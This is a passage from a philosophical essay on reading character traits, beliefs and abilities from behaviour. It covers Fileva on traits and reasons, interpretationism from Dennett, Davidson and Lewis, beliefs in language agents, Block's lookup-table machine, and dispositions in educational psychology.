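Another way to exclude compulsions is to count only the desires with which a person identifies. Bernard Williams described character in terms of projects and desires of this kind. On a weak version, a desire belongs to someone's character unless she actively opposes it. This explains why a man no longer seems loyal when he is trying to overcome his loyalty to a friend so that he can profit from betraying him, even if he finds that he cannot go through with it.

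Fileva gives counterexamples in both directions. A politician who disapproves of her love of power and is trying to get rid of it is still power-hungry until she succeeds. The woman who washes her hands may be proud of it and believe it shows how clean she is. Fileva acknowledges that the first example suggests good and bad traits may work differently. Resisting one's loyalty seems to undermine it, but resisting one's greed does not immediately make one less greedy.

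Some traits are also hard to tell apart on Brandt's theory. A lasting desire for dominance can make one person aggressive, another passive-aggressive and a third manipulative, depending on how they pursue it. In such cases the observer needs to know the behaviour as well as the motive, and the behaviour is easier to find out.

### Why someone acts on one reason and not another

Fileva argues that "he did it because he is honest" does more than vaguely state someone's reason, even if traits are connected with reasons. When we ask why someone did something, we may want to know his reason, or why he acted on that reason when he had others. A trait can help answer either question, but Fileva thinks it is especially suited to the second.

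In her example, Abe finds a wallet containing $200 and an identity card, looks up the owner and returns it. His reason may be that the money belongs to someone else. But he also had a reason to keep the money, and another person might rationally have acted on it. "Because he is honest" explains why Abe did not. If the wallet had been his own, we would not use a trait to explain why he picked it up, because he would have had no sensible alternative. If he had recognised his own wallet and thrown it away for no reason, we would probably think he was ill rather than look for a trait to explain it.

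This account has an advantage over the view that traits exist to tell people apart. Even if everyone always returned lost wallets, each person could still have kept the money without being irrational, so calling them honest would still help explain why they returned it. Fileva can therefore agree with Doris's argument that a whole population might share a trait.

A trait is not always the right answer to her second question. Abe may have returned the wallet because a recent promotion had put him in a generous mood, or because the photograph on the card showed a beautiful woman. Someone who sees him return one wallet cannot tell whether he did it out of honesty or for one of these other reasons.

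Sophia Moreau ties traits to reasons even more closely. She thinks traits are dispositions to respond to normative reasons, meaning considerations that count for or against an act whatever the agent wants. A loyal person who says "I can't do that, it would be disloyal" believes that there are reasons for her refusal and that she could be wrong about them; she is not reporting an inhibition. Fileva accepts that the loyal person sees it this way. But an observer also wants to know why she finds those reasons decisive when a disloyal person in her position would not, and to answer that he needs to know something about her.

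### The man steered by a neuroscientist

In another of Fileva's cases, a man regularly does what will win admiration and envy, but only because a neuroscientist is secretly manipulating his brain. His behaviour fits Ryle's law about vanity, yet he does not act from vanity. Fileva objects that adding clauses to the law to exclude brain stimulation, hypnosis and so on would not explain what these exceptions have in common. Her own explanation would be that the man is not responding to reasons when he boasts.

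Whether the case also counts against Brandt's account depends on how the neuroscientist intervenes. If she moves the man's mouth directly, he need not want admiration, and Brandt can agree that he is not vain. If she instead sustains a desire for admiration in him, Brandt seems committed to calling him vain.

That may be the right answer in some versions of the story. But if the neuroscientist implants the desire once and then retires, the man himself chooses his audiences, prepares his anecdotes and drops the ones that fall flat. He is acting for reasons, and his friends would be right to find him vain. Fileva allows that traits can have many origins. Stinginess, for example, can come from growing up in an economic depression. An implanted desire is a stranger origin, but it is not obvious why it should matter more.

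It seems to matter who is responding to the circumstances. When an audience looks bored, the man with the implanted desire notices and changes the subject, whereas if the neuroscientist is still in control, she notices and makes him change it. An onlooker would see the same conversation in both cases, so they could not tell the cases apart by watching only the man.

### Disgust as a motive

Fileva later qualified her view in a paper that discusses people whose prejudice comes from a gut reaction. In Quentin Tarantino's film *Inglourious Basterds*, a Nazi officer tells a farmer that people have no real reason for hating rats but not squirrels, and that he hates Jews in the same way. Some people who are hostile to homosexuals say they find homosexual acts disgusting. People with such prejudices seem to have vices, even though their motive is more like a phobia than a judgement.

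She considers several ways of distinguishing such vices from phobias. Traits are not always easier to control than phobias, since a proud person may find it harder to grovel than someone who is afraid of spiders finds it to touch one. Reasoning can also change phobias as well as traits. For example, a therapist may ask a patient who is afraid of flying to think about the evidence that planes are safe.

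Fileva concludes that the difference lies in whether normative reasons apply. There are moral reasons not to despise people because of their race, and those reasons apply to the officer whether or not he recognises them, because he can reflect on his hatred and resist it. There is no such reason against avoiding rats. She argues that if rats evolved until they could feel humiliated as humans do, a revulsion towards them would become a moral trait, even if it felt the same as it does now.

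This explains why we blame the officer, but it weakens the idea that traits show themselves in acting for reasons. Fileva's treatment of Huckleberry Finn illustrates the change. Huck believes he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but finds he cannot. In 2016 she held that Huck acts for good reasons he does not fully realise he has. In the later paper she says that good reasons apply to him but that there is no evidence he acts on them. His attachment to Jim stops him, and it is still a virtue.

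The rat example also separates what an observer needs to know about a person from what he needs to know about morality. A man who avoids rats would be the same before and after the rats changed, including in what he was disposed to do when he met one. One could conclude that he had acquired a vice without changing. It seems at least as natural to say that he had the same disposition throughout and that it had become wrong of him not to resist it. On the second description, an observer could know exactly what the man was like and still not know whether to blame him.

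### Recording a generous act

If an act is generous only when the giver has the right motive, an observer who calls it generous has already ascribed that motive. On Christian Miller's account, as *Against Reductivist Character Realism* reports it, a generous person gives something he values, wants above all to benefit someone else for that person's sake, and does more than morality requires. If an observer records ten acts as generous in this sense and then infers that the man cares about others, he has already assumed that conclusion in describing the acts.

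Using Aristotle's distinction, an observer can call an act just or generous because it is what a just or generous person would do, and leave open why this person did it. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* compares doing such an act without having the trait to a beginner playing a piece on the flute before she has a good player's skill. A more cautious observer can avoid the word "generous" and write that a man gave £50 to a flood appeal. Words such as "theft" and "murder" are harder to use neutrally because, as Aristotle noted, they imply that the act is bad. But an observer can write that a man left with someone else's coat without deciding whether he thought it was his own.

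The observer can then look for evidence of the motive by asking the donor why he gave and whether he also helps people in ways that nobody notices. How someone feels afterwards can also be evidence. Aristotle thought that a man who does something through ignorance has acted against his will only if he regrets it on finding out. If a cashier gives a customer too little change by mistake, her reaction when she discovers it may reveal more about her than the mistake did.

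How someone acts after an incentive changes is often better evidence of a trait than more of the same conduct under the old incentive. Suppose the supervisor who received the birthday card retires. If 60 per cent of kind employees would send her another card the next year, but only 5 per cent of flatterers would, a second card multiplies the odds that the man is kind rather than a flatterer by twelve. Someone who started with even odds should now be about 92 per cent confident that he is kind.

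All of this evidence depends on assumptions about the man's mind. His explanation is weak evidence if he is a liar. The second card is weak evidence if he still hopes the supervisor will write him a reference, and it does not help distinguish the kind man from Aristotle's obsequious one.

The requirement of a right motive makes it harder to infer kindness from behaviour, but the inference need not be circular. It would be circular if the observer interpreted every act to fit his first impression, taking a card as evidence of kindness and a missing card as evidence that the kind man had been too busy to send one. If he describes the acts neutrally and decides beforehand what would count against kindness, the next act can prove him wrong. Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics* remarks that we judge a man's character from his actions, and requiring a right motive does not make this impossible.

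A separate worry is that defining a trait may be circular. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* argues that one cannot define a trait by listing the desires that make it up. A list for temperance might include the desires to stop eating when full and to eat only moderate amounts. But John Cassian, who visited the hermits of the Egyptian desert, described one who normally fasted but had eaten with six visitors in turn, out of hospitality, before urging Cassian to eat more. Cassian admired the hermit's control over his appetite, even though he had eaten so often. One could instead list the desire to eat the *appropriate* amount, but the paper argues that one cannot say what is appropriate without relying on an idea of temperance.

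The hermit is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a checklist of motives than for someone who already understands the word "temperate" and wants to know whether it applies to him. The second person can learn that he usually fasts, notice that he broke his fast only for guests, and see what he eats after they leave.

### Traits without a reason

Some traits, such as Fileva's examples of nervousness and naivety, fit the view badly. A woman may have a good reason to sign a document that costs her an inheritance, since a relative has told her it is a formality, but she has no reason to sign it *naively*. A man who searches his bag nervously wants to find his keys, not to be nervous. If he acted nervous for a reason, such as to make a thief underestimate him, he would only be pretending. An observer who discovers a motive for acting nervously or naively therefore learns that the person lacks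 the trait.

Fileva adds that some traits require success. A person is humorous only if others laugh, however much he wants to amuse them. Someone can also be wise even if she thinks wisdom causes suffering and would rather not have it. Fileva's claim that an ambitious person must achieve his goals is less convincing. Many people would call an army private ambitious if he applied for promotion every year and never got it.

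In her later paper, Fileva reserves the term "character trait" for virtues and vices, and calls morally neutral traits such as shyness "personality traits". She can then maintain that character is connected to reasons without claiming the same of personality. But some faults for which people blame each other also lack a motive. A careless driver who fails to check his mirror does not do so for a reason. If he did have one, such as wanting to frighten his passenger, he would be malicious rather than careless. His passenger could better judge whether he is careless by counting how often he checks the mirror than by asking what he was trying to achieve.

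## Reading beliefs and desires from the whole of behaviour

A passenger can count how often a driver checks his mirror without knowing his reasons, but to judge whether someone is honest or kind, an observer usually has to work out what the person believes and wants. Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be best understood as having them. They think that everything a person does and would do is, in principle, enough evidence to work out what that person believes and wants.

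This view can handle cases that defeat simpler tests. A man who refrains from stealing only because he believes God punishes every theft would act like an honest man in any shop, watched or unwatched, and take nothing. But he might pray for help when he saw an open till, and if an unbelieving friend asked why she should not take the money, he might have no answer. An honest man would presumably tell her that it belonged to someone else. An interpreter who knew how both men would act and talk in every situation could tell them apart without looking inside either.

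### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance is to assume that it will work as its maker intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. People take this stance when they play chess against a computer and expect it to move its queen out of danger, though they could not say which circuits will produce the move.

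Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). This seems to make a system's beliefs depend on the observer. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett answered that a pattern can be real even if people can see it only from a certain point of view. His examples were pictures made of black and white dots, in which bars show through varying amounts of random noise. Suppose a picture has 900 dots and nine of them break the pattern. One can send it to a friend by listing the colour of every dot, or by describing the bars and listing the nine exceptions. The second message is much shorter, which is a fact about the picture and doesn't depend on who is looking at it.

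Beliefs and desires shorten the description of behaviour in a similar way. "She wants to catch the 8.15" summarises many movements of legs, doors and bicycle pedals, with an occasional exception when she dawdles. Anyone who refused to describe her this way could not predict where she will be at 8.10. Dennett also compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which help to predict when a chair will tip over even though they are not among its physical parts.

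Two interpreters might see different patterns in the same behaviour, each accepting different exceptions, and predict it equally well. Dennett thought this very unlikely over a whole history of behaviour, but held that if it happened, no deeper fact would make one of them right. For the interpretationist, then, an ideal observer could in principle learn everything about a person's mind from behaviour, though questions about what the person believes or wants might occasionally have no answer.

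### Davidson and Lewis on charity

Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker without any knowledge of the speaker's language. This is hard because what people say depends both on what they believe and on what their words mean. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and a friend calls it a "yawl", which is a similar kind of boat. Either the friend has mistaken the boat for a yawl or he uses the word "yawl" for ketches. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second is more likely.

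Davidson's principle of charity is to interpret speakers, as far as possible, as consistent and as right about their surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* treats these as two principles, coherence and correspondence. Charity here limits the possible interpretations and has little to do with kindness. An interpreter who allowed a speaker unlimited error could take "yawl" to mean a teapot and suppose that the speaker saw teapots everywhere.

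Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, stated the problem more precisely. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history and how its parts depend causally on one another. She must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis preferred a three-step method.

She first works out Karl's beliefs and desires and expresses them in her own language. Under Lewis's version of charity, she should take Karl to believe and want roughly what he ought to, given the life he has had. This allows for honest mistakes, since a man who grew up with a false map ought to believe it. Under the principle of rationalisation, she should also attribute beliefs and desires that make his behaviour a sensible way of getting what he wants. Next, she assigns meanings to his sentences so that he is normally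 truthful and the meanings follow reasonably simple rules. Finally, she uses those meanings to express his beliefs and desires in his own language, and checks that they are the same as before.

### The skater on two ponds

Suppose an interpreter watches a skater whose language she does not know. On the first pond, the skater sees a loaded cart cross the ice and then skates to the middle. On the second, he sees the ice crack under a dog and keeps to the edge, shouting "glim" to the other skaters. The interpreter considers four combinations of beliefs and desires.

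| What he wants | Which ice he thinks is thin | Prediction for the first pond | Prediction for the second pond | Fits his behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to stay dry | the second pond only | middle | edge | yes |
| to stay dry | both ponds | edge | edge | no |
| to fall in | the second pond only | edge | middle | no |
| to fall in | the first pond only | middle | edge | yes |

His movements rule out two combinations of belief and desire and leave two opposite ones. Watching him on more ponds would not help, because she could always reverse both the desire and the beliefs about the ice that she attributes to him. His shouting would not help either, because "glim" could mean "thin" on the first interpretation and "firm" on the last.

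The interpreter can use charity to choose between these interpretations. On the last one, the skater inferred that ice was thin from seeing it carry a cart, and that it was firm from seeing it crack. If he instead believes what the evidence supports, he must want to stay dry, and "glim" probably means something like "thin" or "danger". The interpreter can then predict that he will keep to the edge of a third pond if someone he trusts shouts "glim" there, and she can revise the whole interpretation if he does not.

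The interpreter avoids the circularity that Chisholm and Geach found, because she does not have to define the belief that the ice is thin by behaviour specific to that belief. She proposes all the beliefs, desires and meanings together and compares the whole set with movements and sounds. Ned Block points out in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that the same motions might be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause, but the interpreter need not know in advance which action she is watching. She can decide that the skater was throwing something at the same time as she decides what he wanted to hit.

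However, the interpreter assumed, and never observed, that the skater draws sensible conclusions from carts and cracks. Interpretationists defend this assumption by arguing that something that never drew sensible conclusions from what it saw would have no beliefs at all. Their defence is convincing for beliefs about the ice, but less so for desires, and so for character. An interpreter who assumes that the cashier wants what she ought to want will explain the forty returns by honesty rather than fear of the camera. She would not need charity to choose between these explanations if she knew all of the cashier's behaviour, including what the cashier would do unwatched. But nobody has so complete a record, so charity may amount to giving the cashier the benefit of the doubt.

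In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis also admitted that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way". Unless Karl is unique, facts about others of his kind may matter too, so an interpreter who knew all of Karl's behaviour might still need to know how others behave.

### What interpretationists and dispositionalists share

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the dispositionalist Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Each definition relies on the other, so Stalnaker, like the interpretationists, has to ascribe beliefs and desires together.

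Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of dispositions, whereas interpretationists ask how someone could interpret the agent's behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the difference as mainly one of emphasis. For both groups, what matters is how the agent would act and speak across many possible circumstances, and neither requires any particular structure inside the agent.

This agreement extends only to what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call narrow dispositionalism, which leaves out dispositions to have conscious experiences. Schwitzgebel includes these dispositions, so he could call a man vain even if the man would never show it. An interpreter who had only the man's public behaviour to go on would have no reason to call him vain.

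Interpretationists also have to say why a thermometer does not believe that the room is warm. Dennett answers that a thing has beliefs only if ascribing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. William Child distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having beliefs is enough for having them, from supplemented interpretationism, on which it is enough only if certain background conditions also hold.

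### Beliefs and desires in artificial agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to language agents, which combine a language model with stored records of the agent's observations, plans and goals. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. The program gave one agent the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Little besides this goal would connect these conversations or explain why the party took shape.

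They conclude that all viable interpretationist and narrow dispositionalist theories imply that such agents have beliefs and desires. They think representationalists should agree, because English sentences in the agents' memories help cause their behaviour. On Schwitzgebel's view, agents without conscious experience could be at most borderline believers. Those who define belief by the details of human psychology might deny that such agents have beliefs.

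This result concerns what the theories imply, so a reader who finds it absurd that the party planner wants anything could treat it as an objection to the theories. People get many of their desires from others, so the fact that a programmer wrote the goal into the agent's memory is not a good objection to saying that the agent has the desire. The agent still had to work out whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

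In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List (2025) defends a more cautious use of Dennett's method. He treats the success of an intentional explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. He compares this to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability to drive. On his view, a system could in principle behave just like an agent without being one.

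Critics object that language models are "stochastic parrots", which produce statistically likely text and may answer the same question differently when its wording changes. List draws on a reply by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a system trained only to predict text may still develop internal states that represent the world, because representing it accurately helps with prediction. Whether a system has done so is largely an empirical question. List adds that describing a system's algorithm does not rule out describing its goals, just as describing a voter's neurons does not rule out explaining why she voted as she did.

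*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward 2025) counts a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program may pursue a goal consistently but only in chess, while a language model can discuss almost anything but may change its behaviour because of an irrelevant detail in the prompt. Ward finds the evidence on whether current systems meet his conditions for personhood, of which agency is one, "surprisingly inconclusive". This seems the right kind of doubt for an interpretationist, because it concerns how much of the behaviour fits a single interpretation.

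### Block's look-up machine

A more fundamental objection is that a system could fit an interpretation perfectly and have no mind. This would require the behaviour without the mind, whereas Super-Spartans have pain without the usual behaviour. It is hard to see how something unintelligent could behave exactly as if it were intelligent, but Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could.

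Block argues against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He imagines an hour-long conversation by teletype. Programmers list everything a judge could type first and write one sensible reply to each possibility, perhaps the one his Aunt Bertha would give. For each of those exchanges, they list everything the judge could type next and write a reply to that, and so on until the hour is over. During the conversation, the machine finds the entry that matches what the judge has typed so far and prints the reply. Because each entry covers the whole conversation up to that point, the machine can use the judge's name in the last minute if he gave it in the first.

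A tiny version is easy to build. Suppose the judge has only ten possible remarks and makes three of them. The machine needs a reply for each of 10 openings, 100 sequences of two remarks and 1,000 sequences of three, which comes to 1,110. In general, with *b* possible remarks and *n* turns, the number of stored replies is:

*b + b² + … + bⁿ*

With ten possible remarks and twenty turns, this is more than 10^20. Block supposes that ordinary English has 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. Storing one reply for each thing the judge might type greatly reduces the number, because only the judge's fifty sentences multiply the possibilities. It still requires about (10^15)^50, or 10^750, replies, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

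Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", although it can reply sensibly to anything. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. He argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

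Block claims only that certain ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up every reply, rule out intelligence. He does not think intelligent beings must process information as humans do. If Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms wrote for human journals and made films that humans enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

### Replies to Block

The most obvious difficulty is the machine's size. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge longer remarks and estimates that about 3.3 × 10^367 remarks are possible. Over fifty exchanges, that gives more than 10^18,000 possible sequences of remarks. Block answers that it does not matter that nobody could build the machine, because a claim about what intelligence is has to hold in every conceivable case.

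Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott discusses, respond that Alan Turing claimed only that a machine that did well in his conversational test would in fact be thinking, and never meant the test as a definition of thinking. This is a good defence of the test, but it gives up the idea that having a mind consists in behaving in a certain way. It also makes the inference depend on knowing that no table of replies of the required size could exist. A judge who could make only three remarks, chosen from a list of ten, could not make the inference, because a notebook could hold all the replies.

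Another objection is that the whole of the machine's behaviour includes what it would do in the second hour, when it has no replies left. But the programmers could make a table for a longer conversation, and Block points out that people also stop talking eventually, if only because they die. One might answer that a person could in principle go on talking for ever, given unlimited memory and no boredom. Block thinks this concedes his point, because describing such a person requires distinguishing the mechanisms for language from those for memory and motivation, which is a distinction about what happens inside her.

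Dennett replied to Block that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the computing resources needed. This condition excludes the table, but by adding it Dennett accepts that behaviour alone is not enough, as Block pointed out. Block adds that the condition may not exclude everything it should. A computer that worked out a person's replies by tracking every particle in her body might face no such explosion, and Block thinks it would arguably not be thinking either. He admits that he has not fully argued for this claim, and it is less obvious than his verdict on the table.

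Lewis has less to retract, because his interpreter already knows every physical fact about Karl, including whether he has a lookup table in his head. But Lewis's principles of charity and rationalisation do not require her to disregard what a table produces, so she would need a further principle. Supplemented interpretationists can add one as a background condition. They would then be conceding that an interpreter must sometimes look inside the agent, though perhaps only to rule out a few kinds of mechanism before reading the rest from behaviour.

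McDermott replies that the table might be intelligent after all. Suppose a program accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's psychology. Programmers often make software faster by replacing a loop with a longer series of separate instructions. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, enough changes of this kind could turn the program into a table. The program's replies would stay the same throughout, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it would lose its intelligence.

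This argument is weaker than it looks, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing them all does. McDermott concludes only that nobody can dismiss the possibility that a table that passes the test is an optimised version of a mind. Even so, his case for the table's intelligence rests on its relation to a program that models a mind, and an observer cannot tell from the replies alone whether that relation holds.

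Who is right makes no difference to predicting what the machine will type during the hour. A judge who treats it as Aunt Bertha, with her opinions and her wish to be helpful, will predict its replies as well as he would predict hers. If it types that it would return a lost purse, he can expect it to defend that answer under questioning. But Aunt Bertha might also find a purse in the street, and the machine's table has no entry for what to do with an actual purse.

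## Being able, being inclined and noticing the occasion

Aunt Bertha could be honest and still walk past a purse in the street because she did not see it. She could also see it and want to return it, but not know how to trace the owner. A neighbour watching from a window would see much the same behaviour in both cases, and also if she saw the purse and did not care whose it was.

Besides the ability to act, an agent needs sensitivity, the tendency to notice an occasion for a behaviour, and inclination, the tendency to use that ability once it has noticed. When an agent fails to act, any of the three may be missing, and the failure alone does not show which.

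### "Can" and "tends to"

Ryle explained the difference between capacities and tendencies with a dog called Fido. If Fido can howl at the moon, his owner should not rely on a quiet night, but if he tends to, the owner should expect howling. An agent can do anything it tends to do, but it can also do many things that it hardly ever does.

Claims about ability and claims about inclination need different evidence. We can test whether a pianist can play a difficult sonata by giving her a good piano, a quiet room and time to practise, and judging her by her best performances. Finding out whether she tends to play for guests requires watching her on ordinary evenings, including those when she is tired and nobody asks. A concert recording is excellent evidence that she can play the sonata but almost no evidence that she plays it for guests.

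Thirty ordinary evenings without music would be enough to show that she does not tend to play for guests, but not that she cannot. It is hard to be sure that someone cannot do something, because there may be favourable conditions that nobody has tried.

Doing something once does not prove an ability to do it either. The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the example of a hopeless darts player who happens to hit the bull's-eye but could not do it again. Kenny also noted that he could pick a card from a pack that was either red or black on request, but could not pick specifically a red one or specifically a black one on request. A tester who only asked for "a red or a black card" would see Kenny succeed every time without learning whether he could tell the cards apart.

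J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. The golfer tried in exactly those conditions and missed, but one miss does not show that he cannot hole short putts. Ability has to do with how reliably someone succeeds, so a single attempt is weak evidence of it.

### Abilities as dispositions to succeed

Some philosophers held that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried, which Austin's golfer seems to refute. In the 2000s, Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin revived the idea by putting a disposition in place of the conditional. Fara's version is, in essence:

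*S has the ability to A in circumstances C if and only if S is disposed to A when she tries to A in C.*

Here trying is the stimulus condition and success is the manifestation, so the golfer's miss is no more puzzling than a fragile glass surviving a knock. Vihvelin adapted Lewis's reformed analysis, replacing the blow with an attempt or a choice. Both philosophers wanted to show that people could have acted otherwise even if earlier events settled what they would do. Just as an unstruck glass is still fragile in a deterministic world, a woman who stays in her chair may still be able to stand up.

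On this view, abilities and traits are both dispositions but have different triggers. The pianist's ability is triggered when she tries to play, while the cashier's honesty is triggered when a customer overpays her and consists partly in what she then tries to do. This is why a test of ability can begin by asking someone to try, but a test of honesty would be nearly worthless if it began by asking the cashier to return the money.

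One objection to the dispositional view concerns people who cannot bring themselves to try. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets because they remind him of drops of blood. His arm works, so he would take a sweet if he chose to. But he cannot choose to, and it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. A defender can answer that the man has the ability to take a sweet when he tries but lacks the ability to try. This describes him fairly but leaves the ability to try unanalysed, because it can hardly be a disposition to try when one tries to.

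Randolph Clarke doubted that the dispositions in question amount to the kind of ability that matters for free will. A pianist whose only piano is behind a locked door is still disposed to play when she tries at a keyboard, but in a plain sense she can't play this evening. Philosophers say she has kept the general ability to play but lost the specific ability. An employer hiring a pianist mostly cares about the general ability, but the specific one matters more if the pianist's guests complain that she didn't play for them.

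Barbara Vetter and Romy Jaster argued in 2017 that the new view inherits several problems from the old conditional one, and that differences of principle between abilities and dispositions would defeat any account of this kind. Some abilities fit Fara's formula badly. People understand sentences in their own language without trying to. Trying can even get in the way, as with a woman who dances well until she tries to dance, when nerves make her flail. Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultz and David Boylan suggested a repair in 2017. Roughly, someone is able to do a thing if there is *some* action available to her such that she would do the thing if she tried to do that action. The nervous woman may be able to dance by trying to listen to the band.

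Whichever analysis of these cases is right, a person may fail when he tries to do something he normally does without trying. An observer therefore needs to know whether the person normally does it by trying before taking a failed attempt as evidence of inability.

### Powers that an agent can withhold

Aristotle noticed in the *Metaphysics* that heat can only make things hotter, whereas a doctor's knowledge can make a patient well or ill. The knowledge does not determine which, so he thought that desire or choice must. Kenny took up the distinction in the 1970s. A natural power such as heat acts whenever the conditions are right, but an agent who knows French may have every opportunity to speak it and stay silent. Alvarez has argued that human agency characteristically involves such two-way powers, powers to do something or refrain from it at will.

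In *Testing for the Disposition to Think Critically* (1992), the educational researcher Stephen Norris points out that "aluminium is able to conduct electricity" and "aluminium is disposed to conduct electricity" mean the same thing, because aluminium has no choice in the matter. If a strip of metal does not conduct when there is a voltage across it, and nothing is interfering, it is not a conductor. But a woman standing beside a piano can choose not to play, so her not playing does not show that she is unable to.

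Defenders of Fara's formula might say that it already allows for this, since the same woman can be disposed to play when she tries to play and to keep quiet when she tries to keep quiet. Believers in two-way powers reply that this treats her choice as another trigger, like the voltage, when she herself settles what happens. It is hard to see what behaviour could decide between the two views, but both sides agree that her silence does not show that she cannot play.

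Some human abilities operate whether or not the person wants them to. Someone who knows French cannot choose not to understand a French remark she overhears, although she can hide that she understood it. Her understanding is like the conductivity of aluminium in this respect, so a spy-catcher can try to find out whether a suspect knows French by telling a joke in it and watching her face.

Character traits do not work both ways either, and Aristotle used this to distinguish them from skills. Medical knowledge can be used to cure or to poison, but justice does not equally equip a person to treat people unjustly. He added that making a mistake on purpose counts less against a person's skill than making it by accident, but more against their virtue. A grammar teacher who writes "they was" to test her class still knows her grammar, whereas a cashier who keeps an overpayment on purpose shows less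 honesty than one who miscounts. An observer therefore has to discount deliberate failures when assessing a skill and give them extra weight when assessing a trait.

### The account from educational psychology

Teachers see the difference between being able to reason well and tending to do so when a pupil reasons well in an examination but badly outside it. Perkins, Jay and Tishman (1993), in *Beyond Abilities*, therefore described good thinking in terms of seven dispositions, such as being broad and adventurous, or being metacognitive (monitoring one's own thinking). They argued that each disposition was necessary for good thinking and that the seven together were sufficient.

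In their theory, a disposition to think in some way consists of inclination, sensitivity and ability. This use of "disposition" is broader than the one in philosophy because it includes ability. Philosophers commonly say that someone has a disposition she is too clumsy to act on. Next Level Lab (2021), a research group at Harvard, later applied the same account to a foreperson who has learned to handle complicated logistics. To have the disposition, she must also see why accurate logistics matter to the firm and notice the situations that call for them.

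Ron Ritchhart's *Intellectual Character* (2002), as quoted in *Teaching Dispositions for Learning*, defines dispositions as acquired patterns of behaviour that are "under one's control and will as opposed to being automatically activated". They must also be "coupled with the requisite ability", which they motivate and direct. *How should we teach intellectual character?* (2023) describes intellectual character as an overarching term for the dispositions that go with good and productive thinking. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons in shaping 'intellectual' character* gives the example of a museum visitor who comes to a painting she does not care for. She could walk on, but she stops, wonders what the artist was trying to convey, and crouches to see it from another angle.

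The visitor can decide to crouch, but it is less clear that she can control her sensitivity, because nobody can decide to notice an occasion they have not noticed. She can at most decide beforehand to look out for such occasions, or practise until she sees them. The requirement of control also makes Ritchhart's definition a poor fit for many ordinary traits. People call a man vain even though he does not control his vanity.

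Robert Ennis, who worked on the teaching and testing of critical thinking, accepted that inclination is essential to a disposition but denied that ability and noticing the occasion are. In *Critical Thinking Dispositions* (1996), he says he knows people who would try to clarify a muddled discussion if they realised it was muddled, but who seldom do realise. He knows others who see the muddle and want to clear it up but do not know how. For example, a student may say "I know that this is confusing, but I do not know what to do about it", when she could have asked what the main idea was. Ennis holds that all these people have the disposition to clarify, though he grants that it is not much use to them.

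Perkins and Tishman replied to Ennis that they were not trying to follow the everyday meaning of "disposition". Ennis agreed that scientists may redefine words. In physics, for example, someone who carries a heavy block of ice a long way along level ground may have done no work, and this is harmless as long as nobody confuses the technical meaning with the everyday one. But he feared that teachers would be misled. If a disposition includes the ability by definition, a teacher who has made her pupils eager to ask questions may believe that she has also taught them how.

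Ennis seems right about ordinary usage, at least where inclination is central to the trait. We call someone kind if they want to help, even if they are bad at it. Ennis is less convincing about sensitivity. A man who would comfort his friends if he noticed they were unhappy, but who never notices, is not obviously kind. His friends may reasonably think that he would pay more attention if he cared. For some traits, noticing may be part of caring, which would make the two difficult to separate even in principle.

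Teaching a skill can also weaken the inclination to use it. *Dispositions as Educational Goals* warns that the drill needed to teach very young children to read English may damage their disposition to be readers. A reading test at the end of such a course would measure the children's skill but would not detect this damage.

### Evidence that people do not use what they have

Whether ability, inclination and noticing the occasion occur separately in practice is an empirical question. *Intelligence in the Wild* (2000), by David Perkins, Shari Tishman, Ritchhart and colleagues, argues that everyday thinking depends heavily on dispositions because, outside a test, nobody tells people what intellectual task to attempt. In this group's experiments, participants read stories and marked the flaws they saw in the characters' reasoning. When participants missed a flaw, the researchers first drew attention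 to it, then asked outright for better thinking.

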